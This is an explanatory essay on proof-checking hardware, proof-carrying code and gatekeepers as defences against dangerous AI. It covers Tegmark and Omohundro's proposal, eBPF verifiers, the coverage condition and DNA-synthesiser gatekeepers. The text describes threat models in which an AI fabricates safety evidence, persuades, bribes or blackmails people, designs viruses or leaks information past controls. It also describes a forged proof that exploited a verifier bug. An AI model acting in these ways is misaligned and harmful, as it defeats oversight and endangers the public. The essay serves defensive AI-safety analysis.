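# Replacing the world's unverified computers with hardware that runs only proven code

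## Proof-checking hardware and the computers it would replace

Proof-checking hardware is a proposed computer chip that would run a program only after checking a mathematical proof that the program obeys a stated rule. The check would be built into the chip so that neither the machine's owner nor the program's author could switch it off. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed it in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) as a defence against artificial intelligence more capable than its makers. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Omohundro runs a research company, Beneficial AI Research. Their broader term, provably compliant hardware, covers any device that provably meets a formal rule, such as a lock that opens only for the right key or a graphics processor that will not run unproven code. Of these two examples, only the graphics processor is proof-checking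 hardware as defined here.

A false statement has no valid proof, however clever its author, so a sound check holds against a hostile AI as well as it does against a careless programmer. The assurance is unconditional in the sense that it doesn't depend on the attacker's intelligence, but it does depend on what other hardware is available, because the check happens only on machines built to perform it. Almost every computer in existence is legacy hardware, which runs code without requiring a proof, and anyone with a forbidden program can run it there. Dangerous compute is any hardware able to run a program that could cause the harm in question, though people disagree about where its boundary lies. Coverage is the share of dangerous compute that enforces the proof requirement, and the dispute is over how nearly complete it has to be for the assurance to be of much use.

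### What a proof about a program is

Formal verification means proving, in a logic precise enough for a machine to follow, that a program or device meets its specification, which is an exact formal statement of what it must or must not do. Testing checks a program on some inputs, while a proof covers every input, but only for the property in the specification. Some properties, such as "This program never reads memory outside its own block", are fairly easy to state in logic. Tegmark and Omohundro give "don't drive humanity extinct" as an example of one that is hard to state, and they suggest beginning with narrower targets such as keeping intruders out of computers.

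A formal proof is a list of lines, each an axiom, an assumption, or a statement that follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. A proof checker is a small program or circuit that checks each line in order and confirms that the last line is the statement to be proved. This requires no insight, and with a suitable proof format the work grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length.

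Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. If each place in a proof could hold one of just two symbols, there would be 2^100, or about 10^30, candidates of length 100, nearly all of them nonsense. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that splitting a search of length 2n into two separate searches of length n reduces the number of candidates from 2^(2n) to 2^n + 2^n. For n = 50, the number falls from about 10^30 to about 2 × 10^15. Even so, no general method can settle every statement in the logics that program verifiers use.

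The pair's favourite example of how simple a proof checker can be is Metamath, a minimal language for writing out mathematics in full, for which they cite a checker of about 300 lines of Python. The count varies with the version. Tegmark (2023) gave 350 lines in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, and Omohundro links to a 708-line program in *Regulating AGI*. Any of these is short enough for one programmer to read through. According to the Metamath project, more than a dozen checkers exist, and none makes inferences of its own. On the project's site, David A. Wheeler lists five, in five programming languages, that routinely check the same library of theorems, so all five would have to miss a mistake for it to go unnoticed. Checking is also fast. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) puts the time to check that entire library with Metamath Zero, a newer system, at under 200 milliseconds.

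### Necula's proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee at Carnegie Mellon University applied proof checking to software from unknown sources. They wanted to let ordinary applications install small pieces of code in the kernel, the core of an operating system, where one stray memory access can corrupt the whole machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), they called their solution proof-carrying code, meaning software delivered with a formal proof, which a machine can check, that running it will satisfy a stated specification.

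The host, the machine that will run the code, first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a procedure for turning any program into a logical formula, the rules of inference a proof may use, and a precondition listing what the host guarantees when it calls the code, such as which addresses are readable. The supplier writes a program, applies the procedure to it, proves the resulting formula, and sends the code and proof together.

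On receipt the host derives the formula again, from the code it has actually received. The procedure works backward from the last instruction. Each time it meets a memory read it adds the demand that the address be readable, and each time it meets an arithmetic instruction it substitutes the result into the demands collected so far. If VC₀ stands for everything demanded by the time the procedure reaches the first instruction, the statement to prove is

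for all starting values of registers and memory: precondition ⇒ VC₀

The host then checks the supplier's proof against this statement and, if the proof passes, runs the code any number of times without further checks. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, published the following year, Necula explains that both sides derive the statement because the supplier needs something to prove and the host needs to know that the proof concerns this program. Altering the code in transit will almost always change the statement, so the old proof will no longer fit. If the proof still holds, the altered code also obeys the policy.

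Necula and Lee tried the method on four packet filters, short programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants to see. The filters had between 8 and 47 instructions. On a 175-megahertz workstation, the host took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds to check each proof, while finding one took 5 to 10 seconds with a theorem prover that its makers described as a toy. The checker was about five pages of C. Because the filters needed no safety checks while they ran, they were about ten times faster than the interpreted filters then in standard use. For one filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets, a little over a second of traffic on their network.

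### A loop that stays inside its array

Those filters had no loops, which keeps the proofs easy. A loop shows better what a proof can do. The following program adds up the n numbers in an array a, whose entries run from a[0] to a[n−1]:

```
i = 0
total = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The host's precondition is that n is a whole number, zero or greater, and that those n entries are readable. Its rule is that every read of a[i] must satisfy 0 ≤ i < n. Nobody can check each pass separately, since n might be three or three billion. The supplier therefore sends a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program arrives at the top of the loop. Here it is 0 ≤ i ≤ n. The host derives these conditions:

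- **Entry:** if n ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n.
- **Read:** if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n.
- **Step:** if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n, then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n.

The entry condition is obvious. The invariant gives the left half of the read condition, and the loop test gives the right half. The step condition holds because i and n are whole numbers, so i < n implies i + 1 ≤ n. By induction, the three conditions together cover every pass through the loop for every possible n. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype for Linux in which the checker handles each loop this way and never has to discover an invariant or run through the loop repeatedly.

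Suppose now that the programmer types i <= n by mistake, so the program reads a[n], one place past the end of the array. The read condition becomes "if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i ≤ n, then i < n", which is false when i = n. No other invariant works either, because the program breaks the rule and sound proof rules cannot prove that it doesn't. The supplier also gains nothing by making up a convenient invariant. If the supplier claims 0 ≤ i < n for the correct program, the entry condition fails for an empty array.

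The specification covers only memory, so a version that started total at 7 would pass the check but give the wrong sum every time. Appel and Felten (2001) observed that Necula and Lee's early system enforced simple memory safety, and described ways to state a much wider range of policies, though someone still has to write the policy. Finding invariants is also laborious. Necula and Lee had to write one by hand for a real loop in a 39-instruction routine that checked network headers, though the host then needed only 3.6 milliseconds to check the proof.

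### The same check inside a chip

Tegmark and Omohundro list a framework for provably compliant hardware among the problems they want other researchers to solve, so there is no standard design. But Necula's stages can be applied to a chip fairly directly.

The chip would have to check the exact machine code about to run, but for AI that is not enough. A graphics processor uses much the same routines to multiply tables of numbers whether the model it runs is harmless or dangerous. The models differ in their weights, the billions of learned numbers that those routines read as data. A proof that the multiplication stays inside its arrays doesn't show what the model will do, so a specification of behaviour would have to treat the weights as part of the program. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful proven programs will not be neural networks, because the insides of language models look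 too messy to verify. They would have AI rewrite what a network has learned as ordinary code.

The chip would most naturally check the proof when the program loads. A small loader, fixed in the chip, would derive the formula, run the proof checker and only then hand control to the program. *Mathematical Foundations for Peer-to-Peer Lattice Computation* (2026) sketches a loader of this kind for a specialised processor. Before the firmware starts, the loader checks a proof that results can be merged in any order or grouping without changing the outcome, and that merging with zero changes nothing. Checking the proof before running the code is the right sequence, but this proof falls far short of showing that the firmware is safe.

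After a successful check, the loader would have to stop the code from changing. It could place the code in memory that the program cannot write to, and store a cryptographic hash of it (a short fingerprint of the bytes) in protected storage on the chip. The next time the program started, the loader would compare fingerprints and, if they matched, skip the proof check. A new specification would invalidate all the stored results, and a program that generates code while running, as graphics drivers commonly do, would need a proof for each new piece. The processor could also enforce checks on individual instructions. The patent *System and method for validating program execution at run-time* (2017) describes a processor that begins work on an instruction and verifies the surrounding block of code by the time it decodes, dispatches or commits that instruction. A related patent, *System and method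 for validating program execution at run-time using control flow signatures*, keeps the reference values in a cache for quick comparison. Both inventions verify signatures rather than proofs, but a processor could keep the stored result of a proof check in the same place.

Refusing a program without a valid proof is simple. The loader returns an error and never starts the program, so there is nothing to undo. But the loader would refuse a safe program whose author could not find a proof just as it would a dangerous one, which would burden everyone who writes software.

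In proof-carrying hardware, the subject of *Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3* (2014), a circuit's design comes with a proof about the circuit. Despite the similar name, this differs from proof-checking hardware because the programs that later run on the circuit don't need proofs.

### Signatures and attestation

Many computers already perform checks that sound similar. With secure boot, each stage of the start-up software checks the next stage's digital signature using keys that the manufacturer or owner has installed, and the machine will not start software without an approved signature. With attestation, a chip signs a report of which hardware and software are running, and someone elsewhere can compare the report with a list of what should be there.

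The faulty loop shows that secure boot and attestation don't establish that code is safe. If an approved company signs the version with i <= n, secure boot lets it run, and attestation correctly reports that it is running. Only a proof checker would reject it. The proof checker would also accept the correct version from an author unknown to any manufacturer, which secure boot would reject. Necula and Lee similarly complained in 1996 that a signature establishes where code came from but not whether it is safe. Necula added that even trusted people make mistakes or occasionally act in bad faith.

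Attestation would still be useful with proof-checking chips. An outsider who wants to know whether a remote machine enforces the proof requirement needs a way to find out what kind of machine it is. A signed report from the chip is one way, provided nobody has tampered with the chip.

### What today's computers do instead

An ordinary processor fetches and carries out instructions without first checking what the program will do. Memory protection keeps one program out of another's data, and some instructions are reserved for the operating system, but these restrictions act only while the program runs. As a result, Omohundro writes, people with free access to untracked computers, graphics processors and phones can run and modify whatever AI models they like.

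The nearest thing to proof checking in everyday use is the eBPF verifier in Linux. eBPF lets users add small programs to a running kernel. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier, which is part of the kernel, must prove each program safe before it runs. The program's supplier sends no proof, so the verifier has to construct its own quickly, and it often fails to do this for programs that are safe.

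*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two records one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up u bytes, from 0 to 800, and the second takes up at most the remaining 800 − u, so the program never writes past the end of the buffer. The verifier rejects it anyway, because it tracks the second record's starting point and length as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800, and adds them to get a possible end at byte 1,600. A 33-step, 852-byte proof supplies the missing fact that u + (800 − u) = 800.

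In the patch series *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, Hao Sun (2025) proposed that Linux accept such proofs. A solver of more than 500,000 lines would search for them outside the kernel, where nobody needs to trust it, and a checker of about 5,000 lines would check them inside the kernel. With this change, the kernel could accept 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected.

Cai and colleagues later went through the 5,000 lines and found 13 bugs. One rule for simplifying multiplication ignored the wraparound in computer arithmetic, which makes 64 × 2 equal −128 in signed eight-bit numbers. They used the resulting false equation to forge a 13-step proof that the checker accepted for any program. This seriously qualifies the argument from small checkers. Larger checkers allow shorter proofs, but they contain more code in which a single mistake voids every guarantee. Even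 a tiny checker depends on the procedure that derives the formula and on an accurate description of the processor, and the 300 lines of Python include neither.

The remedy was a replacement checker, Keel, which has its own machine-checked proof of soundness. One part of that proof, connecting the C code to its specification, runs to 52,398 lines. Keel's developers used Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to develop the proofs, and did not have to trust either tool because the proof checker Lean verified every step. Keel checks most certificates in 12 to 13 microseconds. Machines are also starting to take over the work of finding long proofs, which in 1996 was harder than checking them.

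All of this happens in software, though, on processors that would also run a kernel without the verifier. No general-purpose processor or AI chip (a graphics processor or similar accelerator used to train or run large models) on sale appears to require a proof of the code it runs, though some obscure military or embedded part may be an exception. The replacement would start with almost no computers, and possibly none, whose hardware enforces a specification strict enough to stop a dangerous AI program.

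## The case for requiring proofs on every dangerous computer

Tegmark and Omohundro want a worldwide standard that would build proof checking into powerful hardware. No AI, however clever, can do what is provably impossible, so they would make the worst outcomes provably impossible. In a talk three months after their paper appeared, Tegmark explained that the laws of physics should rule out the harm, and that a proof that would merely persuade a judge is not enough.

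Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro don't expect anything weaker than a proof to stop an opponent that is looking for weaknesses. AI companies train their models on human preferences, which makes bad behaviour rarer but doesn't eliminate it. A hostile AI could also fabricate the evidence people use to judge whether a system is safe. A proof avoids that problem because anyone can check it without trusting its author. Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly everything people can), and they would spend a great deal on it. They put the world's economic output in 2023 at $105 trillion and ask whether survival is worth $1 trillion of that, or $50 trillion.

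### What the proposal would require

Tegmark and Omohundro set out three steps. AI systems would first discover useful algorithms and knowledge, then turn these into proof-carrying code. Finally, a global industry standard would require hardware and operating systems to run only code that comes with a proof that it meets a specification, with the strictness depending on the risk.

They compare this to drug regulation. A company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration before it sells a new medicine, and a developer would likewise have to prove that a potentially harmful AI system met agreed safety standards before deploying it. But the hardware would enforce this requirement, because the law would oblige "all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware" to make sure that their machines refused code without a proof of compliance. They don't define "sufficiently powerful".

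The rollout would begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, which an AI could turn directly against people. It would then extend to the graphics processors that run advanced AI, the factories that make them, and the supply chains those factories depend on. Whoever controlled this industry could also slow the development of the most advanced AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate how the parts would work together with a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. In it, terrorists use AI to design a lethal virus, hire a laboratory to make it, release it from drones and spread their message through AI-run social media accounts. Under the proposal, the design software would produce only designs proven safe for humans. Data-centre chips would not run uncertified AI programs, and chip factories would not sell chips without built-in checks. The DNA synthesiser and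 the drones would also require proofs, and the social media accounts would need proof that a human was behind them.

Open-weight models are a major reason to put the check in hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, its weights leaked within a week and spread over a file-sharing network. Nobody can recall such copies, but the two argue that a malicious user couldn't make an open model do anything that violates the specifications "of the hardware it must run on". This argument holds only once legacy hardware is gone or out of the user's reach.

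### Machines already sold

The legal duty falls on providers. Tegmark and Omohundro propose nothing for computers already sold, and they don't discuss recalling them, modifying them or banning their use. In the virus scenario, the factories stop selling unchecked chips, which affects only later sales.

The number of existing machines the duty would reach depends on who counts as a provider. A cloud company rents out the same processors for years, so a law could treat it as a continuing provider and make it withdraw the unchecked ones. A university or a criminal gang that bought a server outright doesn't provide hardware to anyone, so the duty would not apply to it. The comparison with medicines also fails here, because a chip keeps working after its maker stops selling it, while a medicine that can no longer be sold is soon used up or expires.

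The pair also suggest that future graphics processors could require a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep operating, an idea they first heard from Anthony Aguirre. The issuer could shut a processor down by cutting off its tokens. If a stricter standard were adopted later, the issuer could do the same to retire chips that met only the old one. This wouldn't work on chips sold without the token requirement.

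Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a US Senate subcommittee that policing the spread of software seemed essentially impossible (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, 2023). He thought controlling hardware was more promising, because only a handful of producers make high-end chips, in plants that cost tens of billions of dollars. He suggested requiring computers to check the safety properties of each piece of software before running it. At first, computers could check for a signature from an authorised producer. In the most robust version, the software would carry its own proof of safety, removing the need for a cumbersome licensing authority.

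Russell described this as a switch from type-A machines, which run anything not known to be malicious, to type-B machines, which run only what is known to be safe. He called the switch "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users, but thought software vendors could speed it up by releasing new versions that ran only on type-B machines. Two months earlier, in the slides for *Safe AI* (2023), he had sketched the same arrangement, with hardware that runs only certified software and software that runs only on hardware that checks for certification.

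Russell's incentive to upgrade would work fastest on ordinary users, who pose the least danger. An engineering firm that wanted the latest design package would have to buy a type-B machine, and its old computers would become less useful every year. But an old server could still run an altered open-weight model, because whoever altered the model would have no reason to make it require a type-B machine. Anyone able to edit a vendor's program could also remove the requirement, unless the vendor encrypted the program and released the key only to chips with valid attestation.

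It also leaves open what the proof should establish. In the same testimony, Russell said that nobody knew how to write a useful criterion that would prohibit only the AI systems that threaten human existence. A proof check would need such a criterion from the start, whereas a signature check could begin without one because a human authority would decide what to sign.

### The coverage condition

How many unverified computers need to be replaced depends on what else could stop a dangerous program from doing harm. The case for replacing all of them is strongest if nothing else could.

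Let h be some harm and P the set of programs that would cause it if somebody ran them. Let D be the set of machines able to run at least one program in P, so that D is the dangerous compute for h. Suppose that hardware is the only barrier. An attacker can then obtain any program in P and use any machine in D, and nothing stops the program once it starts. Under these assumptions,

h is excluded ⇔ every machine in D refuses every program in P

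If every machine refuses the programs in P, none of them runs, so none can cause h. If one machine accepts a program in P that it is able to run, the attacker can run it there and cause h. "Excluded" means that no program can cause the harm, not just that none will. The condition would be the same for chips that checked signatures or anything else, since it depends only on which programs they refuse.

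Suppose there are three dangerous computers, servers A, B and C. A and B check proofs, while C is legacy hardware that a company bought before the standard took effect. An attacker has an open-weight model, altered to help make a virus, and no proof that it is safe. A and B return errors, but C runs the model, and the attacker needs only one working copy. Adding 997 more proof-checking servers would raise coverage from 67% to 99.9%, but the attacker could still run the model on C.

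Partial coverage does more against accidents. If somebody unknowingly starts a dangerous program on a server picked at random from the thousand, it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of running. An attacker who can't choose machines freely poses a risk somewhere between that of an accident and that of an attacker who can. If 1% of the machines in D are legacy hardware and an attacker gets control of 100 at random, the chance that at least one of them is legacy is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Raising coverage can therefore save lives long before it reaches 100%, but the impossibility that Tegmark and Omohundro promise requires covering every machine in D.

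The result also depends on which machines D includes. If C were a laptop with too little memory to run the model, it would not belong to D, and A and B would already give complete coverage. But if two of these laptops could run the model together, the linked pair would count as a machine in D. Anyone defining D has to consider what people could assemble from smaller parts as well as what each part can do alone.

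Hardware usually isn't the only barrier, though. The terrorists in the virus scenario need a computer to design the virus and a synthesiser to make its DNA. If both steps are unavoidable, complete coverage at either one is enough to stop the attack. Server C could run the altered model, and the attack would still fail if every synthesiser capable of making the virus rejected the order. Tegmark and Omohundro write that AGI computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. Omohundro has since put more emphasis on gatekeepers, which check an AI's instructions to equipment before it acts.

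The best reason to cover the computers as well is that nobody can list every way an AI might cause a catastrophe. Blocking dangerous orders at a synthesiser doesn't stop an AI from breaking into power stations or talking people into a war, but all of these plans need computation. A proof-checking chip blocks only what its specification rules out, so if the specification covers only viruses, the chip will still run a program that attacks power stations.

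### Two meanings of "unconditional"

A chip with a sound proof checker gives the following assurance, where m is the chip and S is its specification:

for every program p: if p has no valid proof that it satisfies S, m does not run p

"Every program" includes programs written by an AI far more intelligent than any human, so the assurance holds however clever or hostile the AI is.

But the statement concerns only m. An unconditional assurance, one that holds whatever the rest of the world does, would have to hold even if somebody else ran p on another machine. For a harm such as a pandemic, with hardware as the only barrier, the chip's assurance would not hold in that case, and no improvement to the checker would help. Tegmark and Omohundro liken the guarantees of compliant hardware to immutable laws of physics, and say that such hardware can no more run forbidden code than the universe can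 operate a perpetual motion machine. The comparison fits a single chip well but is misleading about the world, because perpetual motion is impossible everywhere, while forbidden code can still run on chips that don't check for it.

Some guarantees hold in both senses. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples of an easy specification is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. If a bank proves this about its own computer, the proof covers every message anyone could send, including messages from an AI running on unchecked hardware abroad. A thief with stolen credentials would still get in, since the specification allows it, but the bank needs to replace only its own computer. Similarly, they advise an organisation that wants to be sure its AI never lies or escapes to run only versions that provably don't. This works for the organisation's own AI, whatever its competitors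 do.

Whether every dangerous computer needs proofs depends on whether the specification describes one device's behaviour or the state of the world. "This computer never releases its keys without authorisation" can be true whatever other people run, but "nobody uses AI to start a pandemic" depends on what everyone does.

### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro support their case with the completeness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1929. The theorem concerns first-order logic, the standard language for formal mathematics. It shows that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computer has only finitely many states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently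 powerful AI may well find.

The finite number of states is essential. By the completeness theorem, a statement without a proof must be false in some model of the axioms, but that model might not resemble any real machine. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that this happens in whole-number arithmetic, where any workable set of axioms leaves some true statements without a proof. Those statements are false only in models with extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones, which nobody can use to attack a computer. By contrast, a description of a finite machine can list its states and transitions so fully that every model of the description is a copy of the machine. Any property that is true of the machine is then true in every model, and so has a proof.

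A small example illustrates the theorem. A controller has four states, 0 to 3, where 3 is unsafe. It starts in state 0, and an outsider can press two buttons as often as they like. The "step" button moves it from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 back to 0. The "reset" button returns it to 0. The statement "the state is 0, 1 or 2" is true at the start and stays true whichever button is pressed, so the controller never reaches state 3. This is a proof by invariant, like the one for the array loop. If "step" moves a faulty version from 2 to 3 instead, pressing it three times from the start is an attack. For any finite controller, a complete search of the states will find either a proof or an attack.

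Real computers have too many possible states to search completely. One kilobyte of memory holds 8,192 bits and can be in 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466. A proof that lists them all exists in principle, but it would be too long to write down, and a shorter proof may not exist. A property with no proof is therefore very different from one whose proof nobody has found. The completeness theorem implies a possible attack only when no proof exists, but a proof-checking chip refuses the program in both cases. An attacker has to search the same enormous space, so an attack that exists may also stay hidden, although the pair reasonably don't want to rely on that.

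An attack in this sense is a violation of the specification, whether or not it hurts anyone. If the specification forbids a program from using the network at all, sending a harmless weather report counts as a violation.

Within these limits, the argument gives a good reason to prove the properties of any system that must withstand a very capable attacker, but it doesn't determine which systems those are. It leads to the coverage condition when applied to the three servers with the property "none of them ever runs the altered model". While C is legacy hardware, an attacker can load the model on it, so the property is false and can't be proved until someone replaces or disables C. But the argument also applies to a DNA synthesiser, with the property "this machine never makes a sequence on the forbidden list, whatever instructions it receives". A proof of that would cover instructions from an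 AI on server C, so C could stay as it is. Gödel's theorem supports requiring proofs on every dangerous computer only with the added premise that no barrier after the computer can be made reliable, and the theorem has no bearing on whether that premise is true.

### Training new models under the rule

A rule that powerful chips may run only programs proved to behave safely would apparently also prevent AI developers from training new neural networks on them, because training a network means running it. The chip feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. Each adjustment produces a different network, and nobody has proved anything about how any of them behaves. Tegmark and Omohundro consider large networks too messy to verify easily, yet they count on neural networks to discover the algorithms that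 the proven programs will use.

In a November 2025 talk, Tegmark addressed part of this by proposing that people use their most powerful networks only for learning and deploy only the verified code extracted from them. He had described a toy example in his 2023 talk. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool turned the trained network into a short Python program. They then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data.

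By the time of the later talk, AI systems could turn a human-written specification into both code and proof in 82% of test cases with Dafny, but only 44% with Rust and 27% with Lean. Tegmark also conjectured that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge as code.

But even the network that learned addition ran without a proof throughout its training. That was harmless for addition, but if the conjecture is right, the networks best able to export their knowledge will also be the most capable, and developers will have to run them before any verified code exists to replace them. Tegmark and Omohundro raised a version of this worry in 2023. An AI may need to reach roughly human level before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late. Tegmark and Omohundro's alternative is to have a second AI examine the trained network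 from outside, but somebody still has to train that network first.

A better reply would be to prove something about the training program instead of the network. The specification could require that, whatever values the weights take, nothing leaves the training run except through one channel to the software that extracts and verifies code. Such a proof would cover every possible network, much as the proof about the array loop covers every possible list of numbers, and a chip could check it without anyone understanding the weights. But developers learn a great deal by talking to a half-trained model and watching what it does, and every answer they read is information that leaves by another route. If verification failed, they would have to find out why without looking at most of what the network produced. The proof would also have to account for signals that escape through the physical hardware.

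Governments could instead license a few training centres to use chips that skip the check. Each centre would be a machine in D that accepts unproven programs, so by the coverage condition the hardware would no longer rule out the harm. Safety there would depend on guards, isolated networks and trustworthy staff. The pair proposed machine-checked rules largely because a capable AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail people.

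The remaining option is to accept that training on powerful chips would stop. Some supporters might welcome that, and Tegmark and Omohundro already say that control of the chip industry could be used to slow frontier AI. But their plan needs AI that can write proofs quickly and in very large numbers, because human programmers could never write enough. If the rule took effect before such AI existed, the new chips would run almost no useful software, and nobody could use them to train the AI needed to write the proofs.

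## The case for guarding dangerous equipment instead of every computer

An AI that designs a virus harms nobody until a machine makes the virus. A gatekeeper is a checker placed between an AI and a piece of equipment that lets through only actions proved to meet the rules. If gatekeepers guarded every machine able to make the virus, people could leave the world's computers as they are and let them run anything. Tegmark and Omohundro called such checkers provable contracts in 2023, and by early 2025 Omohundro was presenting them as the way to handle AI systems too complicated to verify.

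### One request to a DNA synthesiser

A benchtop DNA synthesiser makes DNA to order in the user's own laboratory. Suppose that one of these machines has a gatekeeper that accepts only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board draws up. The list holds a million sequences of 1,000 bases each. A base is one of four chemical letters and takes two bits to store, so the whole list fits in 250 megabytes of memory inside the machine. A request then goes as follows:

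1. The AI submits a sequence and a proof that the sequence is on the list. It can run on any computer, and nobody has to trust it. For so simple a rule, the proof can be a single number, say 48,213, giving the sequence's place on the list.
2. The gatekeeper works out what the proof has to establish, using the sequence it actually received: this sequence is the same as entry 48,213.
3. It compares the two, base by base.
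4. If all 1,000 bases match, the gatekeeper passes the sequence to the pumps and valves. Otherwise the machine does nothing.

The harder proof is about the gatekeeper itself. The manufacturer has to prove once, for the gatekeeper's own code, that

for every request x: if the synthesiser makes x, then x is on the approved list

This covers requests from any AI on any computer, so legacy hardware can stay in use. For other equipment, the AI would have to prove more, such as that a plan for switching power lines never overloads any of them, but the gatekeeper would still only have to check the proof.

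Critics objected that nobody can prove a DNA sequence harmless without simulating entire human bodies. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed proving that. People would list the sequences they judge safe, much as committees already approve work in high-security laboratories, and the proof would guarantee only that the machine follows the list. Such a list would be stricter than the screening DNA companies do now, which compares orders with known pathogens. As Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* explains, this screening can miss a pathogen unlike any found in nature. The list would block such a pathogen because it blocks every sequence that hasn't been approved.

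The machine also rejects nearly all harmless DNA. There are about 10^602 possible sequences of 1,000 bases, and researchers buy synthesisers largely to make new ones. If a committee has to approve every new sequence, many laboratories will look for a machine without a gatekeeper. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest a more permissive rule, under which an AI would have to show that a sequence's risk of harmful uses is below a cautious limit. That requires a reliable model of how molecular structure relates to disease, which brings back much of the difficulty that Omohundro's list avoids. The same paper includes synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early targets, which seems right for a fixed list of pathogens.

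### An owner who wants to get round the gatekeeper

A proof about the gatekeeper's code doesn't stop somebody from opening the machine, and with a synthesiser the owner may be the attacker. *Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (Srimokla and Petrie, 2026) sketches a design for this case. A separate processor has each sequence screened and then requests a fresh signature from a regulator, without which the machine will not run. During the run, sensors check that the machine is making the approved sequence. The checks are tied into the controller, the pumps and the reagent cartridges, so removing them would mean rebuilding much of the machine. For laboratories without a network connection, the regulator could sign a few requests in advance, each with an expiry date. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, also argues that cryptography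 can make central screening work for offline machines.

Srimokla and Petrie claim much less for their design than Tegmark and Omohundro do for provable hardware. It should stop skilled hobbyists and small teams, but they expect that a well-resourced state could get past it. No AI can use persuasion or computation to get past a correct check of the list, but the synthesiser's resistance to physical tampering depends on the attacker's money and skill.

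The design also does nothing about synthesisers already in use. Omohundro complained that anybody could buy one for a few thousand dollars with no control over what it makes. When Srimokla and Petrie wrote in April 2026, no law apart from export controls required benchtop machines to screen sequences or customers, although American and European legislators had begun to work on it. Controls on the sale of reagents could reach machines sold before any law took effect, because a synthesiser uses up reagents, whereas a computer needs only electricity.

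### Why phones changed the argument

In early 2025 Omohundro argued that controlling the computers might not be enough. If powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, governments could regulate them. But recent results with small reasoning models suggested to him that even a model running on a phone might be able to cause harm. He concluded that society needs infrastructure that powerful AI cannot subvert.

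If Omohundro is right about phones, the set D of dangerous computers includes billions of them, and replacing them all won't be feasible for many years. With a gatekeeper, the size of D doesn't matter for any harm that has to pass through guarded equipment. Omohundro still wants provable protections on AI hardware, so that people can limit how much computing power an AI gets and whether it can copy itself.

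### Tools and targets

Under this approach, the coverage condition applies to dangerous equipment instead of every computer. If there are several ways to cause a harm, each needs its own guarded step. The machines that may need replacing are laboratory devices, industrial controllers, network equipment and weapons systems. Whether all of them do depends on how an attacker would use them.

An attacker who wants a virus can use any synthesiser in the world, so if 999 out of 1,000 have gatekeepers, the attacker looks for the last one. This is the same problem as the unchecked server, with fewer machines. A waterworks is different because it is the target of an attack rather than a tool for one. To cut off a town's water by computer, an attacker has to get into the equipment that controls that town's supply. If 999 waterworks out of 1,000 are secure, 999 towns are safe from this attack, whatever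 happens at the last one and whatever AI the attacker has. That assurance is unconditional in both senses, like the bank's in the earlier example.

A second advantage of targets is that their owners want the protection. A water company benefits from a gatekeeper even if nobody else installs one, while a terrorist with a synthesiser would want to remove it. Weapons fall into both groups, since an army wants to keep intruders out of its drones but may itself be what others fear. Some targets also depend on each other, however. Power stations share a grid, so losing enough unprotected ones could black out customers of the protected ones too.

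Putting a gatekeeper on every AI would require nearly everyone's consent, whereas Britain can secure its own power grid alone. This difference helps explain why the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research, changed course. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann judges that timely international agreement has become less likely, and turns to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

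Ammann thinks that defenders can win this contest outright. Defenders usually find bugs and patch them, which gives attackers time to use each bug before it is fixed. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, notes that operators of critical systems are especially slow to patch because they can't easily shut those systems down. A proof would eliminate whole classes of bugs at once. The best evidence that this works comes from HACMS, a programme that the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams wrote verified flight-control software, including some for a helicopter that can carry a crew, and expert attackers failed to break it. Those attackers didn't have today's AI, but if the proofs are sound and the specifications complete, a cleverer attacker should do no better. It is much less certain that specifications for a whole power grid can be that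 complete, and Ammann says that getting them right for real systems is still hard.

### How many old controllers there are

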